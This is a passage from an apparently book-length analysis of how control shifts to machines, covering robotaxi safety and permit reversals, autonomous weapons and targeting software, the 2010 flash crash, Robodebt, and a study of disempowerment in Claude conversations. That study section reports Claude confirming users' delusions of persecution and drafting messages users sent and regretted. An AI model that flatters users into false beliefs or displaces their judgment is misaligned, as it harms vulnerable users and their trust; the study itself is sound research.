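The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison is by Kusano and colleagues (2025), who covered 56.7 million driverless miles. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with the federal government, and compared them with the crash rate of human drivers in the same places, on similar roads and in similar vehicles. They sorted the crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those with a reported injury were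 96 percent less common than the human benchmark (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99). The reduction was 92 percent for pedestrians and 82 percent for cyclists and motorcyclists, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. No type of crash was significantly more common than the benchmark.

Everyone who wrote the study worked for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage. Outsiders can check the crash reports but must largely trust Waymo's mileage figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids this problem by comparing only the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. Its results are consistent with the study's, but they can't show how often the cars crash.

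Insurance claims are another check, because claimants have their own reasons to come forward. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers did. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent against human drivers in the latest models, so the newness of Waymo's cars could explain only a small part of the gap. These figures come from a joint study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re.

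The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which has no stake in Waymo, published its own comparison in July 2026. It found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The institute counted many minor crashes that the injury figures leave out, so its lower percentage does not contradict Waymo's. In Austin, though, Waymo's cars had a higher crash rate than human drivers.

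One company's safety record is also a poor guide to another's. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared Waymo's and Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco with human taxi drivers. Waymo's cars crashed less often than the human drivers, and Cruise's crashed much more often. Both samples were small, about a million miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise, but the two companies were driving in the same city under the same regulators.

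Waymo has since extended its own count to more than 270 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, or 82 percent fewer. It also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, about three instead of the 58 expected of human drivers. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison, because at the national average of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about three over that distance. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

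Most of the safety case holds despite these gaps. Even if Waymo's cars reduced injury crashes by only half as much as the company claims, they would have avoided about 420 such crashes. Some passengers also gain control as well as safety. A blind person can call a car at midnight without depending on a relative, and can reliably reach places that were out of reach before.

### The San Francisco power cut

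Crash rates don't capture every way a fleet can fail. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and knocked out the traffic lights at major intersections. Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many did so at once that the staff fell behind and the cars had to wait. A researcher at Stanford CIS observed that some robotaxis blocked others and had to be moved first. Mobile phone networks had failed too, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*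 (2025). Waymo eventually instructed the whole fleet to park and brought the cars back to its depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reported that the company then changed the software to account for regional power cuts.

Each request for confirmation was a sensible precaution. Human drivers also hesitate at a dark junction, but for different reasons and at different moments, while hundreds of cars running the same software can all stop at once for the same reason. Lo and Zhao's model depends on this kind of shared failure. For some hours Waymo lacked what Ashby called requisite variety, because its staff could handle the requests of an ordinary Saturday but were overwhelmed by those of a blackout. The company lost some of its control over its fleet, and streets were blocked for other road users, but no machine took control of San Francisco's streets that day.

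Nobody appears to have been badly hurt, but an earthquake could cause the same conditions along with fires and injuries. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said in *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025) that regulators would be derelict if they did not now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

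### Taking the permission back

In August 2023 California's utilities commission let Cruise and Waymo sell rides in San Francisco around the clock, over the objections of city officials. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over and stopped. The software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car began to pull over, its standard response, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

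The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented the crash. A law firm hired by Cruise found that Cruise staff had tried to show officials the full video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and in December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service.

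People reversed this delegation within three weeks, but they very nearly lacked the facts to do so. The company that stood to lose its permit held the best evidence of what the car had done.

The second reversal came in 2026. Waymo stopped using freeways in May after some of its cars had tried to drive through construction sites. It recalled 3,800 cars in June and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. In November three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November, until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets and recalled its entire fleet.

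Smaller public bodies have had less success. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars around its buses. In December 2025 the company agreed to recall its software but declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Federal regulators opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations came after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Rules California approved in 2026 give local officials somewhat more power. Police can cite a company for its cars' traffic violations, and emergency officials can order the cars out of an area, according to California Insider's *California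 Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*.

### Who gained the control

How much control a person gives up to a driverless taxi depends on what it replaces. Someone who used to drive gives up every decision on the road except where to go, while someone who used to take taxis gives up very little, since a stranger was already driving. Taxi drivers lose the most, because they also lose their work.

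The machine now makes the individual driving decisions, but Waymo has gained the power to set the rules for them. An ordinary taxi firm can tell its drivers to stop for school buses, but each driver decides whether to comply. Waymo can change how 4,488 cars behave with one update, so a single mistake or correction can spread through the whole fleet. Control has moved mainly from many drivers to one company, which the state can still overrule.

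That third level of control has held so far, partly because reversing the decision caused little disruption. Cruise's passengers could call another taxi, and Waymo's passengers can still take the slower streets. If half the people in a city had sold their cars and never learned to drive, the same order from the DMV would keep many of them from getting to work, and officials would think much harder before giving it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such dependence to make AI impossible to switch off. Waymo's fleet, with fewer than 5,000 cars, is too small to test that prediction.

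The safety case makes the problem harder. If driverless cars do prevent four out of five injury crashes, more people would be injured every month without them. A regulator could therefore keep the legal power to ban them and still have a good reason never to use it.

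## Who controls drones and autonomous weapons

People flew most of the drones that commentators cited in 2016 as a sign of machines taking over. A Predator had no pilot on board, but a crew on the ground steered it over a satellite link and decided when to fire. Other weapons select their own targets, and some of them are decades older than AlphaGo. "Drone" can mean either kind, so the word alone is little indication of who is in control.

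| Type of weapon | Who chooses the target | Who or what guides the weapon | Example in service by 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remotely piloted aircraft | A person | A person | Predator |
| Self-guiding weapon | A person | The weapon | Tomahawk cruise missile |
| Weapon that selects its own targets | The weapon, within limits people set beforehand | The weapon | Phalanx gun, Harpy |

The Pentagon calls only the last type autonomous. It defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, 2023). "Engage" here means attack. A Tomahawk missile is not autonomous in this sense, even though it can steer itself for hundreds of miles, because a person picked its target.

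The Phalanx, a gun that defends warships, has been finding and shooting at incoming missiles since 1980. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon on sale since the 1990s, circles over an area and dives into any radar it detects. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) covered munitions that select targets on their own. So machines could select targets long before 2016, but the targets were mostly missiles and radars, which are fairly easy to tell from civilians.

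Armed forces use all three types today, but the evidence that newer drones have selected vehicles or people by themselves in combat is much weaker than the evidence for the other two types.

### Why armed forces want more autonomy

A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. In *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call this link the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. Most crash or drift off course when they lose it. A drone that can recognise its target can finish the attack without a link. Both armies in Ukraine also use another solution, flying drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable that radio jamming can't affect.

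Speed is an older reason. If a ship detects a missile 28 kilometres away, flying at 700 metres a second, the crew has 40 seconds to identify it, decide and shoot it down. If ten arrive together, nobody can consider each one separately. Wiener's warning that people may be too slow to correct a fast machine applies here, but without the machine they would also be too slow to defend the ship.

Drones also need a lot of staff. Bondar and Mande estimate that a typical strike with one small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. Even if a hundred drones shared the rest of the crew, they would still need a hundred pilots. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, so an army that let one person direct ten drones would need many fewer trained people.

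The United States is preparing for warfare of this kind. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The Pentagon group that Bondar and Mande consider best placed to lead the work started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion. Bondar and Mande argue that Russia learns from every engagement and that the United States can't keep up by deliberating. Theories of gradual disempowerment describe this competitive pressure.

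### Why they hesitate

Armies have their own reason to avoid unpredictable weapons, which may attack the side using them. The Pentagon's 2012 list of possible causes of failure, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, includes human error, coding errors, broken communications and enemy cyber attacks. An opponent will also look for weaknesses, as the researchers who attacked KataGo did.

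The law of war is another obstacle. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A weapon that attacks radars rarely has to tell fighters from civilians, since few civilians operate military radars. A weapon that attacks people would have to recognise a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender. Whether the harm to civilians would be excessive depends on what the attack is meant to achieve, and the weapon may have no information about that.

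Commanders are also responsible for what their forces do. A commander who sends out a weapon but cannot foresee what it will attack may take the blame for it, as Uber's safety operator did for the car. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in 2026 that troops "have to be very careful" about how they use AI in lethal operations, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

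These pressures make weapons different from most products in a competitive market. An army finds out the same day if its missiles hit its own aircraft, but a company may not discover for years that it has delegated too much to machines.

### The Patriot deaths of 2003

That happened twice during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry, which showed that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace.

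The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The inquiry found that the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew were in the loop and had the authority to refuse, but most of their information about the target came from the system that had misclassified it.

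On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system was in its automatic firing mode but the launchers were on standby. An officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, without deciding to shoot, and the system fired.

A very accurate classifier can still cause such accidents when almost everything in the sky is friendly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that friendly aircraft make 40,000 flights past the batteries while the enemy fires ten missiles. If the computer mistakes only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it raises four false alarms. Even if it recognises all ten missiles, four of its 14 alarms are false. A crew that knows only that the computer is right about friendly aircraft 99.99 percent of the time will trust its alarms far too much.

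### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people is much weaker. In March 2021 a UN Panel of Experts reported on fighting in Libya, where forces allied with the government in Tripoli had driven back those of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops and convoys, and that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study by the International Committee of the Red Cross, reprints the passage.

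The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone with four rotors that dives into its target and explodes. An operator can fly it manually or let it steer itself by machine vision, according to an article reprinted by the ICRC. The UN panel on Libya described how the weapons were programmed but did not identify a specific attack in which one chose its target. It reported significant casualties among Haftar's forces but did not separate those caused by the Kargu-2 from those caused by remotely piloted aircraft. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from West Point, notes that the panel did not say for certain that such a system killed anyone.

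The Independent reported that STM, the manufacturer, had described the drone as using machine learning to select and engage targets. After the UN report appeared, the company denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Companies have reason to exaggerate a weapon's autonomy in marketing and to play it down when journalists ask about killer robots, so neither statement shows whether a person or the drone chose the target. Wreckage wouldn't show this either, because the same drone can fly in both modes. Investigators would need the mission's settings or the drone's log.

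### Ukraine

Bondar and Mande estimate that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. That is a great change since 2016, but mainly in how people attack. In the typical mission they describe, a pilot flies the drone and a commander decides whether to strike.

Automation has taken over some of the steps in between. Software that recognises targets and helps drones navigate is already routine in Ukraine, according to CSIS. A drone belongs in the second row of the table if it locks onto a tank its pilot has pointed out and keeps following it through jamming. The pilot chose the target but can't call off the attack once jamming cuts the link. People have then lost the third level of control while keeping the first.

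It is less clear whether drones in Ukraine select their own targets. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that plans its route, navigates without GPS, finds a target and decides how to strike it. They say Russia has come closest with a drone called the V2U, but later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both statements could be true if the V2U can select and attack a target, which is all the Pentagon's definition requires, but can't do everything end-to-end autonomy requires. However, they don't describe any strike in which a V2U selected and attacked a target itself. They also argue for faster American adoption, so their account of a Russian lead needs independent confirmation.

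Each side also has software that combines information from many sources. Ukraine's system, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers. It now takes in drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensor data and reports that civilians send through chatbots, and helps units identify friendly forces and coordinate flights. Bondar and Mande want the definition of an autonomous weapon to include any software that selects targets and directs weapons without an operator. This would close a gap. If a program picks a building and a Tomahawk hits it, the missile is no more autonomous than before, but a machine has made a decision that a person used to make.

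### Target lists in Gaza

The most disputed reports of such software come from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that early in the war a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

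The Israeli army denied this account, telling The Guardian that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and check it against international law.

Six sources describing similar practices are more convincing than one, but the public can't check who they were, how many units worked as they described, or how many names on the list led to an attack. The army hasn't published records to support its denial. Broadband Breakfast reports that American technology companies helped Israel track targets, and that the rising number of civilian deaths added to fears that such tools had contributed. The death toll alone can't show whether the tools contributed, because it also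 depends on the choice of bombs and how many civilian deaths commanders were willing to accept.

If the officers' account is right, confirming that a target was male could hardly have caught the errors. One error in ten among 37,000 names would be 3,700 people wrongly marked, and most of them would presumably also have been men.

### When approval takes seconds

Twenty seconds is sometimes enough to check a target. The operator of a ship's gun may need only a moment to see that a fast object is heading for the ship from an area with no friendly aircraft. The crew made the important decisions earlier, when they chose where to switch the gun on and what it could shoot at. Judging whether a particular man belongs to an armed group can take longer, because the answer may depend on months of phone records and on who else used the phone.

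How thoroughly people can check targets depends on how many the software proposes. If a proper review takes half an hour and the software proposes 100 targets a day, the reviews would take 50 hours, or five people working ten hours each. One reviewer spending 20 seconds on each target could approve all 100 in about 33 minutes. If an army buys faster software without adding reviewers, they have less time for each target, even if a person must still approve every one.

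A reviewer who sometimes says no may still add nothing. In this invented example, ten of the day's 100 proposed targets are wrong:

| What the reviewer does | Targets rejected | Wrong targets among those approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approves everything | 0 | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Rejects ten at random | 10 | About 9 of 90 (10%) |
| Rejects eight wrong targets and two right ones | 10 | 2 of 90 (2%) |

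The second and third reviewers reject equally often, so an auditor who only counted rejections could not tell them apart. But the second has no effect on the error rate, and only the third controls which people the army attacks. To have that control, a reviewer needs information that the software did not supply, enough time to use it, and the freedom to refuse. Without these, automation bias is almost inevitable, because the reviewer has no basis for questioning the machine's advice.

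An army could test its reviewers by planting known errors in a practice target list and counting how many they catch, as Skitka's team did with faulty cockpit instructions. It could also record how long each real approval took and what investigators later found at the site. No public figures of this kind exist for Gaza or Ukraine. Outsiders know that armies have approval steps, but not whether those steps stop many wrong attacks.

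### The American rules

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced the 2012 version. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon to destroy radars in a certain area for two hours has arguably exercised that judgment, even if nobody watches what it hits.

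CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase has been central to the American position at the UN. The Arms Control Association criticised the new version for again not explaining what "appropriate" means. Some vagueness is reasonable, since a level of human judgment that suits an attack on a village would make it impossible to defend a ship. But the rule sets no minimum, so it is hard to say what would break it.

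The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask for instructions. Operators must have clear procedures for switching it on and off. Weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks don't need the senior review if an operator supervises them and they target only objects, not people.

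The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official quoted by Breaking Defense. According to the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic, it also doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. In 2023 the Pentagon would not discuss its reviews of autonomous weapons with journalists, DefenseScoop reported. So the public can read the review procedure but doesn't know how many weapons have passed or failed.

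In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on a survey of officials from ten of the military's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment, which the Pentagon's guidelines encourage. The office that teaches staff about those guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten can't represent 300. But if the military doesn't monitor a system, it won't learn when to take a decision back from it.

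The rules may already be changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The memorandum keeps commanders accountable for AI and requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it. It also orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on.

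### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Many people saw the memorandum's treatment of suppliers as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with the AI company Anthropic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' introduction to an assessment of the memorandum by its fellows Nguyen and Horowitz. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that Anthropic, while negotiating a $200 million contract, wanted to keep safeguards against using its model Claude in autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Hegseth insisted that the company allow every use the Pentagon considered lawful. When Anthropic refused, he designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that could expose military systems to sabotage.

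Anthropic sued, and the courts reached different results under different laws. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the designation in March 2026 and in August called it "illegal and baseless", according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion on 25 September. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece that quotes the ruling, explains that the law in the California case concerns hostile or malicious conduct, while the law in the Washington case covers anyone able to disrupt a system, whatever their motives.

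Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon argued that a private company should not limit what the military may lawfully do, and that commanders need to know their software will work when they use it. Both concerns about reliability can be valid, because a model can be too unreliable for autonomous weapons while its supplier's restrictions also make it unreliable for commanders. The two sides disagreed about whether Anthropic could help set the rules, which is the second level of control, or whether only the government could. Neither proposed letting Claude set military goals.

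The case also shows how hard it can be to stop using a system. The Week, citing The Washington Post, reported that the military was still using Claude to support a bombing campaign in Iran after the administration had said it would move away from it. By then, Claude was deeply embedded in military systems. This doesn't show that the government was unable to withdraw Claude, since it was trying to replace it with other companies' models.

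### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. A review conference in December 2021 failed to agree on negotiating a ban because of opposition from Russia, the United States and others, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

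The next review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a compromise that gives government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had called for negotiations. In Geneva, nearly 100 countries pushed for a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

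The handover argument's second premise is that people delegate more and more to machines without anyone deciding how much to delegate in total. Most governments have noticed this happening with autonomous weapons and have tried to decide together how far it should go, as Jedlička's account of resistance would predict. They haven't succeeded so far because several of the states with the most to gain from these weapons can veto the decision. The other states could sign their own treaty and put pressure on the rest, which campaigners say largely worked for anti-personnel mines.

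Compliance with a rule about who chooses the target would be harder to check than compliance with a ban on mines. An inspector can identify a banned mine by looking at it, but a drone that waits for an operator's command may look exactly like one that attacks without it. A software update could also remove the need for a command after the inspector has left. Inspectors would need access to the software and mission logs, which armed forces have strong reasons to keep secret.

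## Delegation to software in companies, governments and daily life

Armed forces keep most of their records of what they delegate to software secret, but companies and governments sometimes have to disclose theirs. A stock-market crash in 2010 and an Australian welfare scheme both led to official inquiries. Neither involved anything people would now call AI, so they help show how much of the problem is new.

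### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered its losses, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. Staff at two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, spent almost five months working out what had happened.

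Regulators traced the start of the 2010 flash crash to a single investment firm. To protect its shareholdings against a fall, the firm decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, for about $4.1 billion. It could have had a person manage the sale, but it used an algorithm that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

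This rule works only if heavy trading means that there are plenty of buyers. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, the algorithm sells 900 in the next one, and if they exchange 50,000, it sells 4,500. That afternoon, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell within seconds. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the regulators' executive summary, quoted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010). They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. The algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although few people wanted to buy. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the firm using it had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts with a mix of manual and automated trading.

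The E-mini stopped falling when the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to rise. Some individual shares kept falling for several minutes, and a few sold for a cent.

Every program did what its owner had told it to, and no trader controlled the result. Wiener's warning about fast machines applies because nobody could have understood the fall in time to stop it by hand. But people had prepared for that by giving another machine a rule for when to pause trading. Within weeks, the SEC extended the idea with new rules under which exchanges stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10 percent within five minutes. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said the joint report confirmed the importance of steps taken since the crash (ThinkAdvisor, 2010).

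The regulators' account may be incomplete. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders he intended to cancel, and argued that this had contributed to the crash. Trading halts work even when nobody knows what caused a crash. They also do little harm, because investors can usually wait five minutes to sell a share.

### Robodebt

The Australian government took more than four years to correct the software behind Robodebt, a scheme to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match, the program could divide the annual figure by 26 and assume that the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

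Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in ten fortnights of full-time work. She then has no job for the other 16 fortnights of the year, claims a benefit and truthfully reports no income. The program spreads her wages evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$16,000. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, she receives a bill for A$8,000 that she does not owe.

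Robodebt's automatic calculation meant that staff investigated less, according to Austaxpolicy. People who received bills then had to disprove them, often with payslips several years old, because the scheme reached back to 2010. ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’* reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people from July 2015 to November 2019.

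A Royal Commission, an inquiry that can compel witnesses to testify, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found the department's use of income averaging neither accurate nor lawful. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted her description of a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the inquiry. According to the preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes had expected to find out how such an unreliable method became government policy, but was startled by the many other ways the scheme failed the public.

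The government could have stopped Robodebt at any time. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes. Tribunals rejected income averaging in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued. It ended only after Deanna Amato took her case to the Federal Court in 2019. The government accepted that averaged tax data alone could not lawfully establish her debt and agreed to court orders in her favour. Soon afterwards, it stopped using averaging as the only basis for a debt. BTW Media notes that no judge had ruled on the whole scheme after a trial. In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) was still dealing with people referred by the Royal Commission.

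Officials and ministers kept the second and third levels of control throughout, since they had chosen the goal of saving money and could reverse every decision. Robodebt is therefore poor evidence that machines take control from governments. The people who received the bills had neither kind of control, and an arithmetical error that a clerk might have noticed in one file affected hundreds of thousands of them. This is strong evidence that a government's power to reverse a decision may do little for the people affected if the government doesn't want to use it.

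### What people let a chatbot decide

Nobody imposes a chatbot's advice on its users in this way, so any loss of control has to come from how they use it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of such a loss in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025.

They looked for three kinds of disempowerment, which they illustrate with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest:

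- *Reality distortion*: the chatbot leads the person to believe that the forest is worthless scrubland.
- *Value judgment distortion*: the person knows the facts, but the chatbot's opinion about what matters replaces their own.
- *Action distortion*: the person asks the chatbot to write to the planning authority and sends a letter that does not express their view.

A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. A small version of Claude first removed conversations that had almost no bearing on the question, such as requests for technical help. A larger version then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A chatbot that fails to correct a mistaken statistic has mild potential for reality distortion, and one that confirms a delusion about a government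 plot has severe potential. In a post about the study, Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5 percent of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1 percent in software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use. Roughly one conversation in 300 involved a user in a severely vulnerable state, such as an acute crisis, and the potential was higher in these conversations. It was also higher among users who were emotionally attached to the chatbot, depended on it to get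 through the day or treated it as an authority, in some cases addressing it as "Master".

In the severe cases, users had usually asked for the responses they got. Some wanted confirmation that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude gave it in capital letters. Others asked for messages to send to a partner, sent them word for word and came back for more. Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence of resulting harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief or acted on one. In 0.018 percent, they had done something that seemed to conflict with their own values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it. Together these come to about 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations. The true number is probably higher, since most people who regret a message don't tell the chatbot.

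The team tracked changes over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't be the whole explanation. The rise coincided with the release of new models, but it was too gradual for the release alone to explain it. People may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started rating it. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people have reason to complain about them, so personal conversations make up more of the ratings.

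Users gave above-average approval to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment. Their approval was below average when they appeared to have acted against their values, but it stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs. This gives some support to Oberman's assumption that reliance raises approval, which underlies his model of an advisor that builds dependence. The evidence that companies train this tendency into their products is weaker. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will like. On 360 prompts written to provoke disempowering answers, choosing the answers it scored highest changed the share of disempowering answers little.

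### How far to trust the figures

The study's first two authors worked at Anthropic when they wrote it, and the company has a commercial interest in low numbers. The other two had already helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they had some reason to expect high numbers. A larger problem is that one version of Claude judged conversations with another, and outsiders can't read the conversations to check its judgment. The team reports that more than 95 percent of Claude's ratings came within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

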